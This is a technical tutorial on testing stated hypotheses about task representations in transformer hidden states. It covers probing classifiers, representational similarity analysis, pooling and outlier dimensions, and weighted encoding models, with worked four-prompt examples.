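# Parameterised probing of transformer layers: how to test a stated hypothesis about task representations

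## What a probe measures, and what it takes to test a hypothesis with one

Probing is a method for studying what information a trained neural network holds in its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. A researcher leaves the network unchanged, records its activations on a set of inputs, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from those activations. If the probe can also predict that property for new inputs, the activations carry information about it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Within three years, other groups had applied it to translation systems, sentence vectors and image models.

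Many questions about language models concern how information is arranged, not just whether it is present. For example, a model might place prompts that call for the same answer close together, or space numbers out in order of size. A probe that only recovers the answer or the number does not test these hypotheses. To test them, a researcher needs to state the expected arrangement before measuring and use a score that will drop if the arrangement is missing.

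### Hidden states and task representations

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention module moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately. Both modules add their output to what is already there. If h_ℓ stands for the vectors of all the tokens after layer ℓ, and one leaves out the normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the computation as

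h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ stands for the vectors once the attention module has made its addition. The part of h_ℓ that belongs to one token is that token's hidden state at layer ℓ. A prompt of 50 tokens in a model of 80 layers yields 4,000 hidden states, and any of them can serve as material for a probe.

A prompt might say that Patricia is reading a book, that Joseph is swimming, and that Oliver, who is Joseph's neighbour, is doing the same thing as Patricia, then ask what Oliver is doing. To answer, a model has to keep track of two facts: the question is about Oliver, and the activity is reading. The task representation is the part of the hidden states that carries this information. The hidden states also carry the prompt's wording, its length and the irrelevant fact that Joseph is swimming.

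The example comes from a numerical task in *Decoding In-Context Learning* (Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues, 2023). Each prompt lists points on a straight line and leaves one coordinate blank. The points (0.44, 13.8) and (0.86, 22.2) give a slope of 20, so the missing value at x = 0.49 is 14.8. The slope is the natural candidate for a task representation.

The term "task representation" has more than one meaning. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders to tell 14 simple tasks apart, such as finding an antonym, from the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 models. The decoders worked at tokens throughout the prompt. The researchers also copied hidden states from prompts with solved examples into prompts without any. This made the model perform the task only when the hidden states came from certain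 tokens, chiefly the colon just before the answer. A decoder can therefore identify the task from a hidden state that would not make the model perform it when copied into another prompt.

### The ordinary probing classifier

The slope task shows the procedure from start to finish. Yousefi and colleagues wrote 256 prompts about 16 lines and ran them through two open models, Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B, without changing the models' weights. At a chosen layer they took the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt and pooled them into one vector, keeping the largest value in each dimension. They then split the prompts into a training set and a test set and fitted a logistic regression to the training vectors, with the slope of the line as the label. There were eight slopes, so the classifier forms eight weighted sums of the entries of the vector h and turns them into probabilities:

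p = softmax(W h + b)

Fitting adjusts the weights W and the offsets b until the training prompts' true slopes receive high probability. The score is the share of test prompts whose slope the classifier gets right. Yousefi and colleagues repeated the fitting and scoring ten times, with a new random split each time. If all eight slopes are equally common, guessing scores 12.5 per cent.

If a probe scores well above chance, the vectors contain information about the slope that a weighted sum can extract. A low score is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder needs to be. Even with answers to all three, we would not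 know where the vectors lie relative to one another.

### A readable slope without clusters

A case with hidden states of only two numbers makes the gap visible. Suppose there are four prompts, with two slopes and two wordings of the instruction, and the model produces these vectors:

| Prompt | Slope | Wording | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 | A | (5, 1) |
| P2 | 20 | B | (−5, 1) |
| P3 | 10 | A | (5, −1) |
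| P4 | 10 | B | (−5, −1) |

A linear classifier that uses only the sign of the second number gets every slope right, for these prompts and new ones that land nearby. Yet P1 and P2, which have the same slope, are 10 apart, while P1 and P3, which share only their wording, are 2 apart. The points form two clusters, one for each wording. The slope can therefore be read out even though prompts with the same slope don't lie together.

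In this example the slope accounts for 1/26 of the variance, just under 4 per cent. Trained networks can show a similar imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that learned to output two features, one easy and one hard. The final step is the same kind of binary classification for both, but in the layer just before it, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent.

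*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes two kinds of layer on which a linear probe can succeed. In the first, the main directions of variance are the factors of interest, and little other variance remains. The second is a very wide layer that holds an assortment of functions of the input. Almost any smooth target can be read linearly from such a layer once it is wide enough. A successful probe alone doesn't show which kind of layer is present. A linear probe can also fail to find a factor that is represented linearly if the network packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

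In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) explain that in recordings of brain activity, under simple assumptions about noise, the distances between all pairs of activity patterns determine how well a decoder can recover any feature. Knowing that one decoder recovers one feature tells us very little about these distances. They conclude that decoding results in general constrain theories of what a system computes less than the distances do.

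### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems arrange their responses to the same items. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini presented it to neuroscientists in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody knows which unit in a computational model corresponds to which measurement channel in a brain scan. RSA doesn't require that matching. For each system separately, the researcher fills in a table of how similar its responses are for every pair of items. The two tables have the same rows and columns whatever the systems consist of, so the researcher can correlate them. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates the idea with São Paulo and Madison, Wisconsin, which differ vastly in size but need not differ in layout.

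A hypothesis can be written as a table of predictions about pairs of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe testing a model by comparing the distances it predicts with the measured ones, and Yousefi and colleagues tested their hypothesis about slopes in the same way. Their hypothesis matrix H holds a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same slope and a 0 for every other pair. Their similarity matrix M holds the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. They called the correlation between H and M "hypothesis alignment".

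The four prompts above form six pairs. The cosine is −0.92 for the two pairs with the same slope, 0.92 for the two pairs with the same wording, and −1 for the two pairs that share neither. The correlation with H is −0.47, even though a classifier predicts the slope from the same vectors without error.

In RSA, directions with high variance dominate the similarities. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first (5 and 1 in the example) raises the alignment from −0.47 to 0.50, although the model has not changed. A hypothesis matrix for wording would then also score 0.50. Yousefi and colleagues standardised their vectors before taking cosines so that a few very large dimensions would not dominate the rest, but standardising does not remove every such effect. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an RSA of small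 networks in which two networks that both computed the parity of a sum, over different sets of inputs, looked less similar to each other than each did to a network computing only simple linear features. A low alignment is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

### Two meanings of "parameterised"

Writers on the subject contrast RSA in this form with parameterised probing because it fits nothing to the labels. Belinkov describes a parameterised probe as one with weights that training adjusts, and says that parameter-free methods such as RSA avoid some of the doubts about what the probe itself has learned. Yousefi and colleagues draw the same contrast and use both kinds of method. Their abstract announces "novel methods for parameterized probing", but the paper does not support that claim. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression, of a kind that their introduction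 describes as routine. They build their hypothesis into the choice of slope as the label and, separately, into the matrix H, which is not used to fit the classifier.

A probe can also be parameterised in a stronger sense, where the hypothesis fixes its form and training adjusts only the details. One hypothesis we could test this way is that the distance between two prompts is proportional to the difference between their slopes. We can add a third slope, 15, to the example, with its two prompts at (5, −3) and (−5, −3). The slopes are now in the order 20, 10, 15 along the second number. Logistic regression can still classify all three, because it treats the slopes as unordered labels. The stronger probe can learn only one linear map, after which distances must be proportional to differences in slope. Under any linear map that keeps the prompts apart, prompts with slopes 20 and 15 in the same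 wording end up twice as far apart as prompts with slopes 20 and 10, but the hypothesis requires them to be half as far apart. This probe therefore fails, which counts against the hypothesis. "Constrained probe" is a clearer name for such a model than "parameterised probe", which describes the logistic regression equally well.

### Four arrangements, from least to most freedom

Researchers can compare a hypothesis with a set of hidden states in four ways, which differ in how much the fit can adjust.

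| What the researcher fits | What a success would show | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: H and M as they are | The vectors already lie as the hypothesis requires. | The hypothesised arrangement does not dominate the similarities, though it may exist in directions of low variance. |
| Weights on the hypothesised features | The named features predict how the vectors differ, and the weights indicate how much each contributes. | Something other than the named features accounts for most of the arrangement. |
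| A constrained map on the activations | Some view of the vectors, of the permitted form, has the hypothesised arrangement, even if other information obscures it in the raw vectors. | No view of that form has the arrangement, although the labels may still be readable. |
| A free classifier | The labels are recoverable by some route, unless the classifier has simply memorised them, and the arrangement remains unknown. | With enough training prompts, the information is probably absent. |

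The original four prompts give different results at each of the first three levels. With nothing fitted, the hypothesis that same-slope prompts lie together fails. With weights fitted to two features, "different wording" and "different slope", a weight of 100 on wording and 4 on slope reproduces every squared distance exactly (100 + 4 = 104 for P1 and P4), so the slope is present but minor. With a map that drops the first number, the hypothesis succeeds, since same-slope prompts are at distance 0 and prompts with different slopes are 2 apart. These results don't contradict each other because each level allows a different amount of adjustment.

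A probe can also predict a layer's activations from features. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does this with an "encoding probe", a regression on several interpretable features at once. Ordinary probes in the same study decoded both lexical and syntactic features with moderate success, but only the encoding probe could compare the two while controlling for the correlation between them. In that comparison, lexical features explained more of the variance in the activations.

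Despite its simple form, logistic regression in practice belongs among the probes with the most freedom in this order, unless the researcher restricts it further or reduces the dimensions first. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a linear classifier can normally fit any labelling of 256 training prompts.

All four arrangements require the researcher to name the property in advance. Belinkov lists this as a limitation of probing because it restricts the work to properties someone has already thought of and, usually, to datasets someone has already annotated. He also warns that choosing properties that seem relevant beforehand can bias the conclusions. This bias can affect a hypothesis matrix as much as a set of labels.

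## Writing the hypothesis down and choosing the prompts

Before measuring anything, a researcher who suspects that a model groups prompts by activity has to turn that suspicion into a prediction about every pair of prompts. The researcher also has to choose prompts for which rival hypotheses predict different results, and decide how to extract one vector from each prompt. These decisions can change the size of the result and even its sign.

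### From a claim to a matrix

A simple example uses four prompts: "Pat is reading", "Pat is swimming", "Joe is reading" and "Joe is swimming". The hypothesis is that the model groups them by activity. The most obvious rival is that it groups them by person, which it could equally well do. Each hypothesis has its own matrix H. Similarity is symmetric, so six entries, one for each pair of prompts, are enough to write out each matrix.

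| Pair | Activity | Name | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat reading, Pat swimming | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joe reading, Joe swimming | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pat reading, Joe reading | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pat swimming, Joe swimming | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pat reading, Joe swimming | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pat swimming, Joe reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yousefi and colleagues used all three types of matrix for their reading-comprehension prompts. Their combined matrix has 1 for pairs that share both features, 0.5 for pairs that share one and 0 for the rest. No two prompts in the small example share both features, so its combined matrix has no 1s.

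Binary matrices suit categories, but claims about quantities need graded ones. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines whether models treat a change in the number of digits as a boundary between numbers, and compares five matrices of hypothesised distances. The pairs 9–10 and 10–11 show how four of them differ:

| Hypothesised distance | 9 and 10 | 10 and 11 |
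|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 1 |
| Difference of natural logarithms | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 1 if the digit counts differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference of logarithms, plus 1 if the digit counts differ | 1.105 | 0.095 |

The fifth matrix multiplies the logarithmic distance by a fixed factor when the digit counts differ. The study was preregistered, meaning that the analysis plan was fixed in advance. The first planned comparison was between the logarithmic matrix and the version with an added step, and the second was between the added-step version and the multiplied one.

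Once the similarity matrix M is in hand, hypothesis alignment is the Pearson correlation between the two matrices:

A(H, M) = Σ(H_ij − H̄)(M_ij − M̄) / √[Σ(H_ij − H̄)² × Σ(M_ij − M̄)²]

The sums run over all pairs of different prompts, each counted once, and H̄ and M̄ are the averages over those pairs. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does the same, using only the entries above the diagonal. The diagonal compares each prompt with itself, so its entries are 1 in both matrices regardless of the model, and including them inflates the score. The study of digit counts instead uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks and suits a researcher who trusts only the order of the predictions.

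### Crossing the features

If Pat only ever read and Joe only ever swam, the activity matrix and the name matrix would be identical, and no measurement could tell the two hypotheses apart. Crossing the features, so that every name occurs with every activity, removes this problem. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, point out that a probe can decode a feature merely because it correlates with another that the model uses. Their set of about 7,700 sentences crosses where a relative clause attaches with the clause's type (subject or object), and its balanced design keeps correlations among 12 linguistic features low.

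The rival hypothesis can also be based on the output that the model has to produce. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial inputs, each made up of an arbitrary identifier, a shade of one of two colours and a variant of one of four shapes. Each of the eight colour-shape combinations had its own label, and the labels did not mark a red circle as closer to a red square than to a blue star. One hypothesis matrix counted the attributes each pair shared (2, 1 or 0), and the other had a 1 for pairs with the same label and a 0 for all others. Early in training, the models' similarities followed the count of shared attributes. Later, in models with enough capacity, they moved towards the label-only pattern.

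These two matrices overlap, because both have their highest value for pairs with the same label. If the 800 inputs are spread evenly over the eight labels, the matrices correlate at about 0.71, so a model that grouped its inputs only by label would still align well with the attribute matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the attribute analysis without same-label pairs and still found the attribute pattern. The label-only matrix is 0 for all the remaining pairs, so it cannot explain any variation among them.

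A researcher cannot cross every feature. Two features with two values each need four prompts, but ten such features need 1,024. It makes sense to cross the two or three features that seem the most likely rival explanations and to hold the others constant, for example by giving all prompts the same length and final words.

### Fixing the prediction before looking

Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, show the benefit of committing to a prediction about geometry. They trained small transformers to follow sequences of operations, such as folding a sheet of paper and then working out which of its original cells a punch would pierce. They also trained some of the models on the exact state of the sheet after each fold. They preregistered the hypothesis that this extra training would compress the computation into fewer effective dimensions and separate it from the part of the hidden states that produces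 the answer.

If the hypothesis was right, the effective number of dimensions should have fallen, and the hidden states should have become less similar to those of a model without the extra training. Deleting the directions in which a probe had found the state of the sheet should also have reduced the model's performance more than deleting random directions.

The data went against all three. The participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, rose from 10.4 to 14.3, and the number of dimensions needed for 90 per cent of the variance rose from 19 to 26. Deleting the probe's eight directions did not reduce accuracy, whereas deleting eight random directions reduced it by half a percentage point and deleting the eight directions with the most variance reduced it by 15 points. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the arrangement of vectors in two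 models and equals 1 when the arrangements match, stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 at every layer.

One measure did move as predicted. An estimate of dimensionality based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours fell from 12.2 to 10.1. Without a registered hypothesis, Gokul and Meher could easily have reported this figure alone and concluded that the training compresses representations. Instead, they printed the original diagram of the hypothesis and labelled it as refuted. Their added claim that no measure supports compression is slightly too strong, since this one does. The evidence also comes from a single training run and 600 prompts.

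The paper's hypothesis refers to "effective dimensions" without naming the measure that would test it. The plan for an alignment study should specify the matrices, the layer, the method of getting one vector per prompt, the measure of similarity, and the result that would count as a failure. Three ways of forming the vector, two measures of similarity, a choice of standardised or raw values, and five layers allow 60 different alignments for one hypothesis, and some of them are likely to look good by chance.

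Gokul and Meher replace the failed hypothesis with a weaker claim that, with the extra training, hidden states move in shorter and more consistent steps from one operation to the next (0.44 units of spread per step instead of 1.18). They planned to study these trajectories in advance, but they adopted this explanation only after the registered hypothesis had failed, so it needs a new test.

### One vector per prompt

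A prompt has a hidden state for every token, but the similarity matrix requires one vector per prompt. Researchers usually take the hidden state of the last token, average over all tokens (mean pooling), or keep the largest value in each dimension (max pooling). *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 methods, including averages over content words only and averages weighted by the attention each token receives.

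In a typical language model, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, which is why Jalouzot and colleagues chose it. The model also computes the first word of its answer at that position. If all the prompts end in the same word, any difference between their last hidden states must come from what precedes it. However, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that the last token is sensitive to its position and to punctuation, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes it as a bottleneck, because a single vector has to summarise the entire text.

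Mean pooling keeps information that is spread over the text, but it dilutes a signal that occurs at only a few tokens. Max pooling preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. Both have a drawback for testing hypotheses about tasks, because two prompts that contain the word "reading" have similar vectors at that word, and pooling carries this similarity into the result even if the model makes no use of the word in its answer.

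None of the three methods has proved best overall. In the same study of concept content, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, and max pooling for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that max pooling did worse than the last token in every comparison, but the directions used for scoring had been fitted at the last token, so the result shows only that they transfer poorly to other tokens. Mean pooling brought small gains for sentiment, none of them statistically significant. These studies measure how well a direction or a classifier detects a concept, and the best method for detection may not be the best for measuring alignment. Yousefi and colleagues compared alignments and found generally lower values with mean pooling than with max pooling, although alignment rose with more in-context examples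 under both methods.

The last token seems the better choice for testing a hypothesis about the answer the model is about to give, and pooling seems better for a hypothesis about the text as a whole. Anyone who pools should consider leaving out the first token. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that its hidden state has a far larger norm than the others in GPT-2 and LLaMa. Since no information reaches the first token from later ones, prompts that begin with the same token have the same hidden state there. Max pooling would copy the largest values of that hidden state into every prompt's vector.

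### When a few dimensions dominate

For two vectors u and v, cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Dimensions with large values contribute most to this sum. Suppose the vectors have 400 ordinary dimensions, each equal to 1 or −1. Two related prompts agree in 300 of them and have a cosine of 0.5. Two unrelated prompts agree in 200 and have a cosine of 0. Adding one dimension that equals 60 for all four prompts raises the cosines to 0.95 and 0.90, which are closer together but in the same order. But if that dimension equals 20 for one of the related prompts, their cosine drops to 0.78, and the unrelated pair looks more similar.

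Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both effects in real models. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 supplied 99 per cent or more of the average cosine between random tokens. To test whether such "rogue dimensions" also determine which pairs look similar, they removed the most influential ones and compared the new cosines with the old. In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed without one dimension explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the originals, compared with 99.8 per cent for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

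Their most successful remedy was to standardise each dimension:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i over a collection of texts. Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardising against human ratings of how similar pairs of words are, and it improved the match in nearly all layers. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the variance of the rogue dimensions was the problem. Late layers had also seemed to represent word meaning worse than middle layers when measured with raw cosines, but this decline disappeared after standardising.

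Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a few dimensions 10 to 100 times larger than the median in every transformer it examines, including Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B. The largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025). *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect, with the largest dimension accounting for 9 per cent of the variance on average and between 1 and 17 per cent in individual models.

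A large dimension does little harm if it barely varies. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the information in very large activations varies little between inputs, which would raise all cosines together. A researcher can check for the harmful case by measuring the share of total variance in the most variable dimension. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, calculated this share for 19 models and got 41 per cent for GPT-2, 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 per cent for Mistral-7B. In the nine models where it exceeded 1 per cent, cosines had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the reference similarities of sentence pairs. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the correlation to 0.42. Comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values raised it by 0.05 over the original cosine. In the other ten models,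 none of the 18 alternatives tested was usefully better than the cosine.

A large difference in one dimension also dominates Euclidean distance, so switching to it does not solve the problem. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so Euclidean distance and cosine rank all pairs identically. For other vectors, Euclidean distance also reflects differences in length, which makes it useful if the hypothesis concerns length or intensity. Jalouzot and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for its simplicity, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* uses both it and cosine as primary measures.

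Standardising can also remove something that matters, because it shrinks outlier dimensions to the same scale as the rest. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that in fine-tuned models a single outlier dimension can be enough to perform a task with few errors. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, trace outlier dimensions in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words. It therefore makes sense to name one version, standardised or not, as the main result in the plan and report the other beside it.

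### The four prompts worked through

Suppose the researcher has standardised the vectors for Pat and Joe against a large collection of other prompts and computed their cosines, once for the bare prompts and once with solved examples before them. The values are invented.

| Pair | Shared feature | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat reading, Pat swimming | Name | 0.80 | 0.55 |
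| Joe reading, Joe swimming | Name | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Pat reading, Joe reading | Activity | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pat swimming, Joe swimming | Activity | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pat reading, Joe swimming | None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pat swimming, Joe reading | None | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The activity matrix has two ones and four zeros, so its average is 1/3 and its squared deviations add up to 2 × (2/3)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 4/3. The same holds for the name matrix. The deviations of M from its average add up to zero, so the numerator reduces to the sum of those deviations over the two pairs where H is 1.

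Without examples, the average similarity is 0.57, and the deviations in the order of the table are 0.23, 0.21, −0.07, −0.05, −0.17 and −0.15. Their squares add up to 0.1558. The alignments are:

- Activity: (−0.07 − 0.05) / √(4/3 × 0.1558) = −0.12 / 0.456 = −0.26
- Name: (0.23 + 0.21) / 0.456 = 0.97

With examples, the average is 0.563 and the squared deviations add up to 0.1231:

- Activity: (0.187 + 0.167) / √(4/3 × 0.1231) = 0.353 / 0.405 = 0.87
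- Name: (−0.013 + 0.007) / 0.405 = −0.02

Had the researcher left the diagonal in, the first of these four values would have been 0.33 instead of −0.26.

The shift from name to activity is more gradual than a complete switch. Even without examples, prompts with the same activity are 0.10 more similar on average than prompts that share nothing. With examples, prompts with the same name are still 0.17 more similar.

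| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with activity | −0.26 | 0.87 |
| Alignment with name | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Alignment with the combined matrix | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Extra similarity from a shared activity | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Extra similarity from a shared name | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The alignments exaggerate the switch because the two hypothesis matrices are not independent. Crossing names with activities makes the two independent across prompts, but two different prompts that share an activity can never share a name. Over the six pairs, the matrices correlate at −0.5, so a strong name effect pushes the alignment with activity below zero. In a design with k names, k activities and one prompt for each combination, the correlation is −1/k, which is only −0.1 for ten of each. Writing each prompt in several wordings also weakens the correlation. The combined matrix is a poor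 substitute because it already scores 0.70 without examples, when the similarities depend mostly on the name.

Alignment with activity can even rise when nothing about the activity changes. If the examples had only lowered the two same-name similarities to 0.42 and 0.40 and left the other four alone, it would have gone from −0.26 to 0.98. The extra similarity from a shared activity would have stayed at 0.10. (Six pairs built from four prompts are also far too few for a significance test.)

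The comparison also gives every standardised dimension the same weight. For example, in vectors with 4,000 dimensions, 40 might take the value 1 for reading and −1 for swimming, while 1,000 others separate Pat from Joe in the same way. A shared activity then adds 2 × 40/4,000 = 0.02 to the cosine, and a shared name adds 0.5. If nothing else distinguishes the pairs, alignment with the activity hypothesis is −0.47, even though the 40 dimensions alone arrange the prompts exactly as the hypothesis requires.

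Those 40 dimensions may be the ones the model needs. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked the dimensions of a model's hidden states one at a time and tested the model on abstract algebra questions. Most dimensions made almost no difference to accuracy when masked, but a very small number caused a sharp drop. Raw cosines weight dimensions by the size of their values and standardised cosines weight them equally, but neither accounts for how much the model depends on each dimension.

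## Fitting weights to several hypothesised features at once

Hypothesis alignment tests one matrix at a time, but several features usually affect the same vectors. Suppose ten independent features contribute equally to the similarities between prompts and together account for them completely. The matrix for any one feature then correlates with M at only 1/√10, or about 0.32. A researcher who tested only that feature could not tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or just incomplete.

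Overlap between the hypothesis matrices, as with the four prompts about Pat and Joe, adds to the difficulty. The combined matrix doesn't solve this, because it assumes that both features count equally. It is better to estimate all the features' contributions together from the same table of similarities.

### Feature-reweighted RSA

Neuroscientists developed a related method called feature-reweighted RSA. Its "features" are the units of a network or the measurement channels of a brain scan, not properties named in a hypothesis. For two standardised vectors x and y, ordinary RSA averages the products x_i y_i over all p units. The reweighted version gives each unit its own weight:

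s(x, y) = Σ β_i x_i y_i / p

A regression then chooses the weights β_i so that these similarities predict a second similarity matrix as well as possible.

In *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, Kaniuth and Hebart (2022) used three image-recognition networks to predict how similar pairs of pictures were in people's brain activity and in their judgements. Reweighting the units significantly improved the fit in 119 of 168 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 8. They also simulated a choice between a model with all of the true structure plus irrelevant noise and a model with only part of the structure but no irrelevant units. Ordinary RSA favoured the incomplete model, while reweighting favoured the complete one.

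So many weights make overfitting a serious risk. The largest layers had 802,816 units, but the largest set of pictures had 118, which gives only 6,903 pairs. Kaniuth and Hebart therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored it on pictures it had not seen. They split the data by picture, not by pair. With 100 pictures in five groups, 80 pictures give 3,160 training pairs and the other 20 give 190 test pairs. The 1,600 pairs that combine a training picture with a test picture are excluded, because training on them would leak information about the test pictures. It makes sense to split data by prompt for the same reason.

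Flexible fitting can also hide real differences. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of networks trained from different random starting points. In that comparison, flexible measures failed to tell certain layers apart, while an inflexible one succeeded. The flexible measures were not scored on held-out data, so overfitting may explain their failure.

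### Metric-learning encoding models

Weights on individual units don't show whether the name or the activity matters more. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) instead weight the hypothesised features in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. Their method predicts the distance between two hidden states from the features on which the two inputs differ.

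For each pair of inputs i and j, the researcher writes a difference vector Δ_ij with one entry per feature. An entry is 1 if the inputs differ on that feature and 0 if they agree. With the features in the order name, activity, the vector is (0, 1) for "Pat is reading" and "Pat is swimming", and (1, 1) for "Pat is reading" and "Joe is swimming". The predicted squared distance is

D_ij² = Δ_ijᵀ W Δ_ij

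where W is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entries of W are the weights of single features, and the others describe interactions between pairs of features. W must be positive semi-definite, which means that the product cannot be negative whatever Δ is. Kaniuth and Hebart imposed no such restriction in their main analyses. Without it, a weight of −0.1 on wording would put two prompts that differ only in wording at a squared distance of −0.1, which is impossible.

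If d_ij is the measured distance between two hidden states, the fit looks for the W that minimises

Σ (Δ_ijᵀ W Δ_ij − d_ij²)² + λ‖W‖²

The sum runs over all pairs, each counted once. The second term penalises large weights, and cross-validation sets its strength λ.

The problem becomes much simpler if W is diagonal. Each predicted squared distance is then a sum of the weights of the features on which the pair differs:

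D_ij² = w_1 Δ_1 + w_2 Δ_2 + … + w_m Δ_m

This is an ordinary regression of squared distances on columns of zeros and ones, except that no weight can be negative. Each weight is the predicted squared distance between two inputs that differ only on that feature. Jalouzot and colleagues used this version for all their results on BERT.

### Fitting the four prompts

The measured quantity in the example is 1 − cosine similarity, which is half the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1. Two pairs differ only in activity, two only in name and two in both.

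| Pairs that differ in | Average 1 − cosine, without examples | Average 1 − cosine, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Name only | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With no penalty and no intercept, least squares gives one equation per feature. Four pairs differ in name, and two of those also differ in activity. Without examples, the distances add up to 2.16 for the four pairs that differ in name and 1.60 for the pairs that differ in activity.

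- 4 w_name + 2 w_activity = 2.16
- 2 w_name + 4 w_activity = 1.60

Without examples, the solution is a weight of 0.45 for the name and 0.17 for the activity. With examples, the totals on the right are 1.74 and 2.10, and the weights are 0.23 and 0.41. The name's weight falls by about half, and the activity's weight more than doubles. The activity's weight is positive even without examples, although its alignment there was −0.26.

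Leaving out an intercept affects these weights. An intercept is the predicted distance between two prompts that agree on every listed feature. If nothing else varies, such prompts are identical and their distance is zero, which justifies omitting the intercept. If the prompts also vary in wording, an intercept can absorb that variation. Including one changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.10 without examples, and to 0.17 and 0.35 with them. These equal the extra similarities from a shared name and a shared activity in the earlier comparison.

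Whether the fit includes an intercept matters most in the artificial case where the examples lower only the two same-name similarities, to 0.42 and 0.40. The activity weight then rises from 0.17 to 0.43 without an intercept but stays at 0.10 with one. Four prompts are not enough to tell which version is right, because no two of them share both features. Writing each prompt in several wordings would provide pairs that do.

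### Interactions between features

The two weights slightly overestimate the distance between prompts that differ in both features (0.63 instead of 0.59 without examples). An off-diagonal entry in W corrects this by adding a term that applies only when both features differ. Here the term is −0.11, and the weights for name and activity become 0.49 and 0.21.

Geometrically, this correction compares the sides and diagonals of a quadrilateral whose corners are the four prompts. Each side joins two prompts that differ in one feature, and each diagonal joins two that differ in both. The squared sides of any quadrilateral add up to at least as much as its squared diagonals, with equality only for a parallelogram, so the interaction cannot be positive in a two-by-two design like this one. It is zero only if switching from reading to swimming moves Pat's vector exactly as it moves Joe's. A clearly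 negative value suggests that the model represents the activity differently for different people, although scaling all vectors to length 1 can also make the value slightly negative.

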